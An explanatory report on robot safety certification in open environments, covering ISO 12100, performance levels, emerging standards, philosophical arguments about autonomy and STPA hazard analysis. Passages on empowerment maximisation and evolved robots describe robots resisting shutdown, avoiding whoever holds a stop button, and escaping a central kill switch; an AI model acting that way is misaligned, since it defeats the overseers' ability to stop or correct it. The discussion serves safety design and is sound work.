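# Whether robots in open environments can be predictable enough to certify as safe

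## What robot safety standards require, and what "predictable" means in them

Robot safety standards are published requirements that manufacturers follow to keep their robots from injuring people. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and safety officials write them, most often under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. A draft becomes an International Standard only if at least 75% of the national bodies that vote approve it. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator requires it.

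These standards developed around industrial robots. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves along three or more axes. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, was shown in Chicago in 1961, and General Motors used it to move die castings. A robot of this kind stands in one place and repeats a program, usually behind a fence.

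Makers now also want to sell robots for homes, care homes and streets. These are embodied robots, which sense, decide and act through a physical body, so their actions change what they sense next. If a robot bumps a chair, for example, it then has to deal with a changed room. A home or a street is an open environment, meaning that nobody can fully specify its objects, people and events before the robot goes into use. People disagree about whether anyone can predict a robot's behaviour in such a place well enough to certify it. Certification here means a formal finding, by the maker or an outside body, that a machine meets a stated standard, so it provides no assurance beyond what that standard covers.

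ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who draft standards. It warns that the public misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm, and a product is safe if people are "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". The term therefore covers only hazards that somebody has already recognized. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society.

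### The ISO 12100 procedure

ISO 12100 is the base safety standard for all machinery, and Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces it unchanged as a national standard. More specialised standards add to it, some covering a single kind of safeguard and others a single kind of machine. A standard for a particular machine takes precedence where it differs from the others. ISO 12100 sets a fixed order for the designer's work. Suppose the machine is a wheeled robot with one arm that clears tables in a care home.

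The designer first sets the machine's limits. Use limits cover what the robot is for and who will be near it, including their age, strength, eyesight and training, and whether visitors or children may enter. Space limits cover the arm's reach and the room people need around it. Time limits cover how long the joints and motors last. Other limits include temperature, moisture, dust and how clean the place must be.

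The designer next looks for hazards over the machine's whole life, from transport to scrapping. They list every task people will do on or around the robot, including cleaning and fault-finding. They consider the robot both when it works as intended and when it does not because of a failed part, a software error or a damaged floor. The search must cover "reasonably foreseeable" hazards, and the later steps depend on it because they address only the hazards it identifies. Whether such a list can ever be complete for a home or a street is harder to answer.

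For each hazardous situation, the designer then estimates the risk from the severity of the possible harm and its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is and how well a person could avoid or limit the harm. The same robot arm therefore poses a greater risk to a frail resident who cannot step aside than to a nurse. The estimate need not be a number because, according to a note in the standard, the data for many applications will support only a qualitative judgement. The designer may not assume that the risk is low because there have been no accidents. The procedure also assumes that any hazard left without protection will eventually hurt someone, so the designer does not have to predict when.

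Evaluation follows, which is the decision whether the risk needs reducing. If it does, Standards Malaysia's text prescribes three steps in strict order:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or shrinks it. The care-home arm could be lighter, slower or weaker.
2. Guards and protective devices, such as a fence with an interlocked gate, or a sensor that stops the arm when a person comes close.
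3. Information for use, meaning warnings, instructions and training requirements.

The steps come in this order because experience has shown that a weak motor stays weak, while guards can fail or be bypassed and people may not follow instructions. Information can never replace safer design or guards where those are practicable. After each step, the designer estimates the risk again and checks whether the change has created a new hazard. If the risk is still too high after the last step, the flowchart allows the designer to go back and set the limits again. The maker of the care-home robot could exclude stairs or mealtimes, for example. Much of what engineers later call operating limits (the places, tasks and conditions for which they have argued that a robot is safe) comes from resetting the limits in this way.

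The last step also loses the most effectiveness outside a factory. An employer can train workers and require protective equipment. ISO/IEC Guide 51 notes that this might not happen in a home or a public place, so a robot for those places has to rely more on its design and protective devices for safety.

### Predicting the people

The word "predictable" occurs once in the definitions in ISO 12100, where it describes human behaviour. The standard defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a machine in a way the designer did not intend, but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This idea has changed little since the 1999 edition of Guide 51. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, takes nearly the same wording from that edition.

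The examples in Standards Malaysia's text show how much human psychology the designer must consider. They include a person's reflexes when something goes wrong, carelessness, taking the "line of least resistance", pressure to keep the machine running whatever happens, and the behaviour of children. The designer must also ask who would have a reason to defeat a safeguard, such as staff working with a light barrier that halts production every few minutes. Guide 51 adds that the design should account for known human behaviour even if a supplier feels customers are using the product wrongly.

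These standards require the maker to anticipate the types of behaviour a competent person would think of, not what a particular resident will do on a particular afternoon. They differ on whose foresight counts. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the catalogue text for ISO 10218-2, refers to misuse that can reasonably be foreseen by the integrator, the firm that builds a robot into a working installation. A draft for self-balancing robots refers instead to what the manufacturer can foresee. The integrator of an arm in a factory cell knows the room, whereas the manufacturer of a household robot will never see most of the rooms it ends up in.

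### How rarely a safety function may fail

Many protective measures depend on electronics. If a sensor must stop the arm when a person approaches, the sensor, logic and brake together perform a safety function, meaning one whose failure would immediately raise the risk. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, uses performance levels from a to e to limit how often such a function may fail dangerously. The designer uses the risk assessment to set the required level, then shows that the circuit reaches it. The older and more general safety integrity levels (SIL) from IEC 61508 correspond to these performance levels as follows.

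| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 3 |

Engineers calculate these rates from the mean time to dangerous failure of each component, the share of faults that the system's self-tests catch, and the chance that a single cause, such as heat or a voltage spike, disables two channels together. They also account for the architecture. A single channel with no self-testing can reach level c at best. The higher levels generally need two channels that check each other, arranged so that no single fault disables the function.

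At the better end of level d, the protective stop of one robot running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 1,140 years. Across the whole range of level d, ten thousand robots running continuously would have roughly 9 to 88 of these failures a year. A failed stop can lead to injury only if someone needs it before it is repaired.

The bigger reservation is that the rate covers only hardware. ISO 12100 defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to do its job, and a note excludes items that consist only of software, which do not wear out. ISO 13849-1 sets rules for writing and testing software but does not give it an hourly failure rate. A protective stop at level d can therefore be very reliable while the program that steers the arm sends it somewhere it shouldn't go, even though no component has failed. The performance level measures how likely the stop is to work when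 needed, but not how often the steering program will make it necessary.

### Which standard covers which robot

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | All machinery | 2010 edition in use; revision in draft |
| ISO 10218-1 | The industrial robot itself | New edition published 2025 |
| ISO 10218-2 | Industrial robots built into cells and applications | New edition published February 2025 |
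| ISO 13482 | Service robots, personal and commercial | 2014 edition published; second edition a final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial mobile robots | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

The two parts of ISO 10218 are the mature standards. According to ANSI, the 2025 edition of part 1 sorts robots into two classes for functional safety and adds a test of the maximum force a manipulator can exert, along with requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. But part 2 does not cover the care-home robot, both because it excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, and because it leaves out the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

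Service robots fall under ISO 13482. According to ISO's entry for the standard's second edition, its safety requirements are based on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. The final draft of that edition was registered on 24 July 2025, according to the Albanian standards body DPS, and was still in the approval phase in June 2026.

Robots that balance on legs or on two wheels had no standard of their own. BSI, the British standards body, explained in a proposal for new work that the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO's *Robotics*, the draft of ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, which makes stopping them a separate problem. *How global safety standards for humanoid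 robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a component maker in the working group, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 looks unlikely.

Even then, the standard will apply only in an "industrial environment", which the draft defines as a workplace where the public is excluded or has restricted access. ISO limits the scope of its working draft for other industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, in the same way. The definition depends on who may enter and doesn't require the place to be tidy or unchanging. This limit is sensible because trained adults are easier to predict than young children. But it leaves ISO 13482 as the only published standard in the table written specifically for robots among the general public. ISO's *Robotics*, the working draft of ISO 25874, would add requirements for service robots used with people of any age or ability,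 but it is at a much earlier stage.

The base standard, ISO 12100, is also being revised. DIN opened a draft for public comment in Germany until 14 September 2026 (*Safety of machinery*, 2026), and Certifico, an Italian trade site, lists the international vote on a third draft as closing the next day. In the United States, Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported the last part of a national series on industrial mobile robot safety, which covers the duties of companies that use the robots.

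China is moving faster, at least in its plans. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) described a draft plan with a 2028 deadline. Its industrial requirements would cover "structured and semi-structured" settings. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry went further and announced a consultation on mandatory standards for humanoids, according to 周 and 张's Xinhua report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). One standard would govern ethical design, and eight others include standards for mechanical and electrical safety. The consultation, open from 3 to 9 December, concerns the plan to write these standards, so makers do not yet have mandatory requirements to test against. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety published between 2021 and 2025 and found that the use of key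 safety standards in research also lagged behind the technology.

### Three things "predictable" can mean

People who argue about whether a robot is predictable often mean different things, which this report calls exact, bounded and statistical prediction. Exact prediction is knowing which movement the robot will make. Bounded prediction is knowing limits that every movement will stay within, such as a maximum force or speed, without knowing which movement it will be. Statistical prediction is knowing how often harm will occur over many hours or miles of use.

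ISO 12100 mainly requires a machine to stay within limits. In Standards Malaysia's text, the control system must keep the range, speed, acceleration and load of movements within safe values, allowing for effects such as a swinging load. The text also says that good control design can avoid "unforeseen" machine behaviour, but its examples are a machine that starts unexpectedly, changes speed without control, fails to stop or drops what it is holding, all of which breach a limit or a command. The examples don't include a robot that reaches for a cup slowly and gently by an unusual route.

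Performance levels are statistical predictions of how often a safety function will fail, not of how often people will be injured. No step in the procedure requires a robot's behavior to be exactly predictable. Old industrial robots were exactly predictable because they repeated a program, but that is not necessarily what made them safe.

A death in the United States on 29 March 2018 shows why it was not. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relies on a single document, accident record 104653.015 of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. A 63-year-old employee went into a robotic cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment so that the employee could watch the robots move and confirm that the problem was gone. Nothing went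 wrong while three robots ran through their first two cycles. On the third, the employee stepped into one robot's pod, and the machine came down on the employee's head and forced it onto a jig, a fixture for holding parts, where a probe pierced the skull.

The account doesn't mention a malfunction. If the third cycle repeated the first two, the employee had just watched the fatal movement twice and was well placed to predict it. Why the employee stepped in is unknown. ISO 12100 covers this kind of case in a note to its definition of unexpected start-up. According to the note, a start during the normal sequence of an automatic cycle is not "unintended", but the operator may still not expect it, and safeguards should be used to prevent such accidents. The standard also includes fault-finding in its list of tasks to consider, and it requires the designer to allow for tasks during which people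 have to suspend the protection.

The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from CDC, the US public health agency, describes an earlier death that fits the same pattern. A Unimate robot pinned a die-cast operator on 21 July 1984. The robot's program had 27 steps and took about a minute. The operator got into the working area despite a safety rail with an interlocked gate. An engineer who knew all 27 steps could have predicted where the arm would go, but that knowledge would not have kept the operator out of the way or limited how hard the machine could press.

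## The philosophical argument that a self-governing robot cannot be built to specification

The Unimate that killed the die-cast operator ran a fixed program of 27 steps. A robot that clears tables in a care home cannot follow a fixed program, because the trays, chairs and people keep moving, so its maker has to let it decide more for itself. Riegler (2008) argued in *The paradox of autonomy* that this leads to a contradiction. In his view, nobody will be able to tell a truly self-governing robot what to do, so the robots best equipped to live among people will be useless to them as servants. If he is right, a maker cannot promise what such a robot will do, which makes it hard to certify as safe.

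### Riegler's argument

Riegler starts from the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, who divided robots into industrial, professional service and personal service robots. Thrun thinks personal robots need a high degree of autonomy, partly for safety and partly because "people are less predictable than most objects". The safety reason is easy to accept, since a robot that had to wait for an operator before steering round a toddler would be more dangerous than one that steered by itself.

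However, the argument depends on moving from one kind of autonomy to another. A robotic lawn mower has subgoal autonomy, or "s-autonomy", because a person sets its goal and it chooses the steps, such as which strip of grass to cut next. A system with emerging autonomy, or "e-autonomy", would develop its own goals. Riegler suggests that subgoal autonomy may be inadequate in complex surroundings, because a goal specified in advance can turn out to be vague, outdated or worse than an alternative. For example, "keep the dining room tidy" doesn't specify whether a robot should clear away half a plate of food when a resident has fallen asleep over it.

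He then points out that designers specify outputs, such as the mower cutting the grass efficiently, whereas animals act to control their inputs, meaning what they perceive, an idea he takes from William Powers. A thirsty animal drinks however much it takes to stop being thirsty. The simplest case is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Powers pictured higher animals as a stack of such control loops, in which each level sets the target for the level below. An observer can see the animal's behaviour, but not which input it is trying to hold steady or the target it is holding it to.

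The last premise comes from the biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that an outside event can trigger a change in a system, but the system's own structure determines what that change will be. The same shout can bring one dog running and send another under the table. Instructions to systems with emerging autonomy would likewise "only trigger changes in them", without specifying the result. Designers want a robot that carries out tasks, but on this argument a robot that can really cope has goals of its own, and the more of that independence engineers build in, the less anyone can command it.

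Riegler illustrates how hard it would be for an engineer to work out such a machine's behaviour by studying it, using the example of a closed box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four possible outputs. Each of the 16 combinations of input and internal state could lead to any of the four outputs, so there are 4¹⁶ = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different boxes. Someone with only a record of the inputs and outputs would have that many models to test. This figure leaves out the rule by which the box moves from one internal state to the next. If that rule can also vary freely, there are 2⁶⁴ possible boxes, or about 18 billion billion.

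He thinks people get round this by treating complicated things as what the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster called trivial machines. A trivial machine has no internal states and always gives the same output for the same input. A doorbell comes close. People often simplify robots this way by attributing human motives to them, which makes the robots feel familiar but doesn't explain how they work.

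The obvious objection to the closed box is that the engineer who built it can open it. Riegler offers a partial answer, taken from Maturana, that describing a system's parts and describing its behaviour in its surroundings are separate activities, and a description of the parts does not contain the behaviour. This is true, but a maker who knows the wiring still has far fewer than 4.3 billion candidates left, even though learned controllers are hard to read and logicians have proved limits on what anyone can deduce from a program.

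Riegler acknowledges, as a counterexample, that people have lived with autonomous and partly unpredictable creatures for thousands of years and have used the horse for transport. But he cites Jared Diamond's finding that people domesticated only 14 of 148 mammals. A species has to meet all six conditions: it must be cheap to feed, grow fast, breed in captivity, have a pleasant disposition, not panic easily, and live in a hierarchy that a human can take over. Riegler compares the pleasant disposition to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put the protection of people first, and calmness to a robot not acting randomly when something unexpected happens. Because robots share no ancestry with humans, he suspects that they might meet none of the conditions.

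I would not put much weight on the 14 in 148.

Farmers had to work with the wild mammals that existed, whereas a robot maker can discard a bad design and try another. The cat is a more useful comparison. Riegler counts cats as undomesticated because they do not obey commands, yet millions of people live with them. They can do so because a cat is too small to do serious harm, while a tiger that obeyed nine commands out of ten would still be too dangerous to keep as a pet.

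### What it would take for a robot to have its own goals

Riegler says little about how to build a machine with emerging autonomy. The fullest attempt at an answer comes from enactivism, which treats the interactions between living beings and their environments as central to all mentality (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) asked what a robot would need for its goals to really be its own.

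Froese and Ziemke first conclude that having a body is not enough to give a robot goals of its own. An embodied robot has a loop between acting and sensing, but so does a thermostat, and the thermostat's goal belongs to whoever set the dial. Adding inputs labelled "hunger" and "thirst", as one researcher had done, does not help, because the labels mean something only to the people reading them. Froese and Ziemke borrow a contrast from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared a target-seeking torpedo with an animal. The torpedo exists whether or not it is running, but the animal has to keep going to exist, so it has something at stake. By this standard, the care-home robot has a body but is not embodied in the way an organism is, because it is still the same robot after its battery runs flat.

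The argument is based on two requirements for a self-governing system. *Constitutive autonomy* means that the system continuously produces and maintains itself under conditions that would otherwise break it up. In a living cell, for example, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals that metabolism depends on from leaking away. *Adaptivity* means that the system can tell when it is drifting towards the edge of survival and can act to move back. Without adaptivity, any state short of death would be as good for the system as any other.

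An engineer cannot assemble a constitutively autonomous agent from parts, because the agent's identity would then come from outside it. The engineer can only set up conditions in which an agent forms itself, and Froese and Ziemke want the designer to have no direct influence on the result. Building such a robot to specification is therefore impossible partly by definition. If a self-governing robot is one whose values no designer sets, then no designer can specify its values. That definition does not rule out specifying other properties, such as the robot's weight.

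The experiments they review fall well short of the goal. In the most suggestive one, Ezequiel Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to drive towards lights while keeping the firing rate of each artificial neuron within a set range. Whenever a neuron left its range, a built-in rule altered the strength of its incoming connections. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, a change they had never experienced. At first the robots drove away from the lights, which pushed their neurons out of range. The connections changed until the firing rates returned to range, and some of the robots started driving towards lights again.

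This is impressive, but evolution just happened to link settled neurons with useful behaviour. Froese and Ziemke point out that a controller could bring its neurons back within range while the robot kept doing the wrong thing. A safety engineer should worry about that possibility, which can arise even if the robot has no goals of its own.

Some other projects came closer to self-production but were less like robots. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a cell that repaired its own membrane and drifted towards higher concentrations of the substance it fed on. EcoBot-II, a physical robot, ran on microbes that digested biomass, but it did not build or repair itself. As of 2009, nobody had made a system that met both requirements.

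Thirteen years later, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, accepted that machines that physically produce themselves had proved difficult to design. They took up Di Paolo's alternative, which was to give robots habits. A habit such as drinking coffee every morning keeps itself going, because the bodily processes behind it depend on regular repetition. It can also die out, so there is something to maintain. A robot with such habits would judge situations by whether they helped sustain those habits, and it would need no metabolism.

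To describe such a robot mathematically, they turn to the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Its starting point is that a living thing must keep to a limited set of states. Human body temperature stays within a few degrees, and fish stay in water. The "surprise" of a sensory state *s* is its improbability for that kind of creature, written −ln *p*(*s*). A creature cannot calculate this directly, because a sensation has too many possible causes, but it can calculate a quantity called free energy, *F*, which is never less than the surprise:

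*F* ≥ −ln *p*(*s*)

By keeping *F* low, the creature keeps its surprise low and stays among the states it can survive. An agent that plans ahead chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy, balancing what it prefers against what it could learn. In a simulation by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, an artificial bacterium chose between swimming straight and tumbling in this way, and moved towards food at least some of the time.

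If the free energy principle holds, a self-governing agent stays by its nature within a limited set of states, even if nobody knows what it will do next. Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer deny this. They argue that organisms go through open-ended and unpredictable transitions, such as metamorphosis, and that a system that keeps returning to the same states would forget its history. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that an exploring agent lets its free energy rise for a while, and that real systems can break the model's assumptions temporarily but still meet them on average.

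That may be a good defence of the biology, but it is little use for safety, because a robot arm's speed limit has to hold at all times, not just on average. The states in question are also those that sustain the agent or its habits, and a habit can sustain itself while doing harm, as the paper's example of smoking shows.

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, offer a value that a robot could calculate from its own body and surroundings. Empowerment is the most information that a robot's actions *A* could carry into its later sensor readings *S*′:

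*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *I* measures how much the readings reveal about the action, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the robot could choose its actions. A robot with eight actions that reliably lead to eight distinguishable results has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A switched-off robot has zero. According to the paper, a robot maintaining its empowerment would therefore try to stop anyone from shutting it down.

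This is a serious but predictable problem for a protective stop. The designer knows in advance what the robot will tend to resist and can put the stop circuit where the robot's actions cannot affect it. The robot might still learn to keep away from the person holding the button.

### Evolved robots

Engineers can lose control of a robot's design long before the robot has goals of its own. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) considers robots that reproduce. Each robot has a digital specification, its equivalent of DNA. Software mixes the specifications of two successful parents or randomly alters that of one, and a facility builds the offspring from 3D-printed parts and a store of ready-made motors, sensors, batteries and processors. Such robots could adapt on the spot in mines, in nuclear plants or on other planets. *Robot Evolution* calls this second-order engineering,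 because people design the process that designs the robots.

When they wrote, most evolution of this kind had taken place in simulation, but they expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve more or less by themselves to appear within a decade. They worried about three outcomes. Robots could multiply and use up local resources. They could evolve harmful ways of doing their jobs, such as cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Or they could become so capable that they arrange people's lives. They proposed three controls and acknowledged the weaknesses of each.

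| Control | How it would work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Central reproduction | One or a few centres build all the robots, limit their numbers, test each one and can halt production with a "kill switch" | Robots find another way to reproduce, which the authors think very unlikely, or people grow too fond of them to use the switch |
| Prediction | Simulations show where evolution is heading | Accurate models are beyond current reach, and robots may stop sharing their data |
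| Built-in values | Robots do not want to reproduce outside the centre | Mutation changes the values, so every new robot needs checking |

For the remaining gaps, Eiben and colleagues suggest requiring a data recorder, like an aircraft's, and controlling the supply of an ingredient the robots need. They also note that a centre could inspect a specification and destroy it before building anything.

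The central facility looks like much the strongest of these, because it lets an evolving population be treated as a series of individual machines. Once a robot leaves the printer, its body is fixed and a technician can put it on a test bench. This would be expensive, because a certificate normally covers every copy of a model and here each robot would need its own. The parts store could also limit the robots. If it stocks only weak motors, no descendant will ever have a strong one, although a specification might call for several weak motors on the same joint. Limits on each robot would not prevent the locust problem, which comes from the number of robots.

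### Testing the argument

By the enactivists' standard, no robot on the market has emerging autonomy. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, said that the AI systems of the day, including evolved robots, were not autonomous in this sense, because the experimenter decides what counts as an individual. Robots are far more capable now, but a robot sold in 2026 still gets its spare parts from a factory and its training objectives from its maker. Riegler was also writing about future machines, and accepted that people could still treat the robots of his time as trivial machines. Froese and Ziemke, who wanted better scientific models of living minds, conceded that what embodied AI lacks might not matter to engineers at all.

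Thrun's point about unpredictable people shows that a household robot needs subgoal autonomy, but not that it needs goals of its own. Moving from the first to the second is the weak step in the paradox, and it is easy to miss because "autonomy" can mean either. Pianca and Santucci complain that papers on AI and robotics often leave the term undefined or use it ambiguously.

The best reply is that the line between the two kinds is blurred. Müller (2012), reporting on a research meeting in Groningen in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, concluded that autonomy is relative and a matter of degree. If so, a robot with a vague enough task is already partway to setting its own goals, because the subgoals it picks come to matter more than its instructions. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to expect to predict exactly what a robot told to keep a dining room tidy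 will do. It is less clear that people lose out. Müller's subtitle, "Less Control, More Flexibility and Better Interaction", is close to the opposite of what Riegler feared.

A self-regulating system can still be predictable. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps the room near 20°C, so anyone who knows the setting can predict the temperature. They cannot predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and open windows. Riegler is therefore right that a system that controls its input cannot also have a fixed output, but an engineer can choose an input worth controlling. If a robot regulates its distance from the nearest person, its path across a crowded room is unpredictable, but the distance is predictable if the regulation works. Conversely, the designs of evolved robots are hard to predict even though these robots have no goals of their own in the enactivists' sense.

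A defender of the argument can answer that somebody set the thermostat to 20°C, whereas a system with emerging autonomy would choose its own setting. An observer would not know which input the system was holding steady, or at what value. Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, go further. As Kiverstein and colleagues explain their view, meaning can affect what an agent does only if the way it engages with its environment is partly indeterminate. On that account, no amount of study would let anyone predict a real agent exactly.

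Even so, bounded prediction is still possible. All 4.3 billion of Riegler's boxes have the same four outputs. If none of those outputs can hurt anyone, the engineer doesn't need to know which box is in use, and any output that can hurt someone can be disconnected without knowing the wiring. Similarly, a motor that cannot exceed a certain force stays within that limit however the robot's behavior changes. Cutting the power stops the motors without requiring the robot to interpret an instruction, although stopping them is not always safe for a robot that balances.

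The enactivists' strongest remaining reply is that these limits assume a fixed body. A system with constitutive autonomy makes its own parts, including any part meant to limit it. A limit measured in the factory would then be of little use, and only outside constraints, such as the machine's supply of energy and materials, would still hold. So the argument counts against bounded prediction, but only for a kind of machine that nobody is selling. The care-home robot cannot grow a stronger motor. However, a limit on force will not stop it from turning on a gas hob, because it can do that slowly and gently with the motor it has.

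## Whether the hazards of an open environment can be listed in advance

The ISO 12100 procedure covers only the hazards that the designer lists, so it protects a resident from the gas hob only if the designer has thought of the hob. A competent engineer can list nearly everything that matters in a factory cell by walking round it. A kitchen has far more to list, and its residents keep using it in new ways.

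### The argument from unlistable uses

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argued that nobody can write a complete list of the uses of an object. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, but their argument also applies to safety standards, because many household hazards are uses of objects that go wrong.

Roli and colleagues start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what surroundings offer an agent, good or bad. A step can be climbed, and a locked door prevents entry. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people also use it to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues call the number of such uses indefinite rather than infinite. There may be only finitely many, but nobody can know them all beforehand, because what an object is good for depends on the goals and abilities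 of whoever uses it, and those keep changing.

A long list of hazards would not be a problem in itself. Thirty objects in a kitchen make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, which a computer can check quickly. Roli and colleagues respond to this point with the example of Lego. The bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways, but their shapes determine all the possible combinations from the start. Once a child also has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say what the parts are, let alone what they can make.

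Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another, either. An engine block makes a good paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so a program that lists the block as a paperweight has no reason to record its corners. It could deduce that the block can crack coconuts only if somebody had already told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. A robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but on this account it could not tell that this matters and that the block sliding left when pushed does not.

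The claim about robots looks weaker now than it did in 2022. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that training on web data helped a controller called π0.5 handle unfamiliar objects, and the web describes many unusual uses for objects. Roli and colleagues can reply that training still fixes a program's categories implicitly and that designers still choose what counts as success. This disagreement hardly matters for safety, because a robot can lay a tea towel against a lit burner without having any concept of a towel as fuel.

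The people in the house matter more, because they invent new uses for things and will invent some for the robot. A resident might hang washing on its arm, or hold on to the arm to get out of a chair. A good designer would anticipate someone using the arm to stand up, but if Roli and colleagues are right, there will always be some use the designer missed. They accept that anyone can extend a formal model to cover a new case once it turns up, but they think the extending never ends. They compare this to Gödel's proof that no formal theory of arithmetic is complete, and concede that mathematicians very rarely meet the statements their theory can neither prove nor disprove. We can't tell from their argument whether unlisted hazards would be just as rare in kitchens.

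### Clearing a kitchen table

Suppose a woman of 80 tells her robot to clear the kitchen table after lunch, while her three-year-old great-grandson is visiting. The robot stacks things on a counter next to the hob.

| Item | What a standard checklist catches | What depends on the context |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | It could strike or trap someone | The woman is leaning on it to stand up |
| Bread knife | A sharp edge moves near people | The child can reach the place where the robot puts it |
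| Mug | Hot liquid could spill | She is still drinking from it |
| Tea towel | Cloth could catch in a joint | The nearest burner is lit |
| Drinking glass | It could break | It holds paint thinner, because someone is cleaning brushes |
| Five tablets in a row | Perhaps nothing | She laid them out to keep track of her doses |

The entries on the right all seem obvious in hindsight, but nobody can say how many rows are missing.

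The tablets are the most awkward case. The robot tidies them into a cupboard, the woman can't remember whether she has taken the midday ones, and she takes them again. Nothing touches her, no part fails, and the robot does what she told it to. She was relying on the table to remind her what she had taken, a use that no furniture maker or robot maker had in mind.

### Grouping hazards by energy

A designer could list the ways a body can be harmed instead of the situations a robot might meet. ISO 12100 already groups hazards by origin, such as mechanical, electrical and thermal. The list of energies that can injure someone is short, and it doesn't grow when a resident finds a new use for an object. An engine block can fall on someone's foot whether the resident uses it as a paperweight or to crack coconuts, so a limit on how much the robot can lift, and how high, covers both uses.

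This works well for the energy the robot supplies, but badly for energy that is already in the room. The gas, the paint thinner and the tablets can do harm by themselves, and the robot only has to move something a short way to set it off. The designer's list will include "thermal" and "chemical", but the designer still has to know which objects in this particular kitchen belong under those headings, and the list of those objects is as open-ended as before.

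The robot can't simply keep away from everything either. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise explains that other mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact and stopping when a person comes too close. She points out that the whole value of a humanoid is "to go out and touch things in the world".

### Starting from the robot's actions

Another approach is to go through what the robot can do and ask when each action would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out such a method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in *STPA Handbook*. Older methods mostly assume that accidents begin when a part fails, so engineers estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the results. But Leveson and Thomas collected accidents in which every part worked. In one, a car rental company in Washington State had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car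 if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks came. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to breast screening with a robot, with attention to accidents that can happen even when every part works.

The analysis has four steps.

To define the purpose of the analysis, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury, and then the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines "hazard" more narrowly than ISO 12100, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case surroundings. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or move the nearest town, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. For the kitchen robot, the hazards might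 include dropping what it is carrying, pressing on a person too hard, and leaving an object where it can burn, cut or poison someone. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The team then rewrites each hazard as a constraint, for example that the robot must not leave hot, sharp or poisonous objects within anyone's reach.

Designers can partly answer Roli and colleagues by assuming the worst, because they then don't have to list everything in the robot's surroundings. If they assume a child can reach every low surface, they don't need to foresee the great-grandson.

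The team draws a diagram of the **control structure**, showing who or what controls what and what feedback comes back. Here the woman instructs the robot, planning software chooses an object, the arm and gripper move, and cameras and force sensors report the result. Each controller works from a process model, its stored information about the thing it controls. Accidents can follow when the process model is wrong, for instance when it lists the mug as finished but the mug is full of hot tea.

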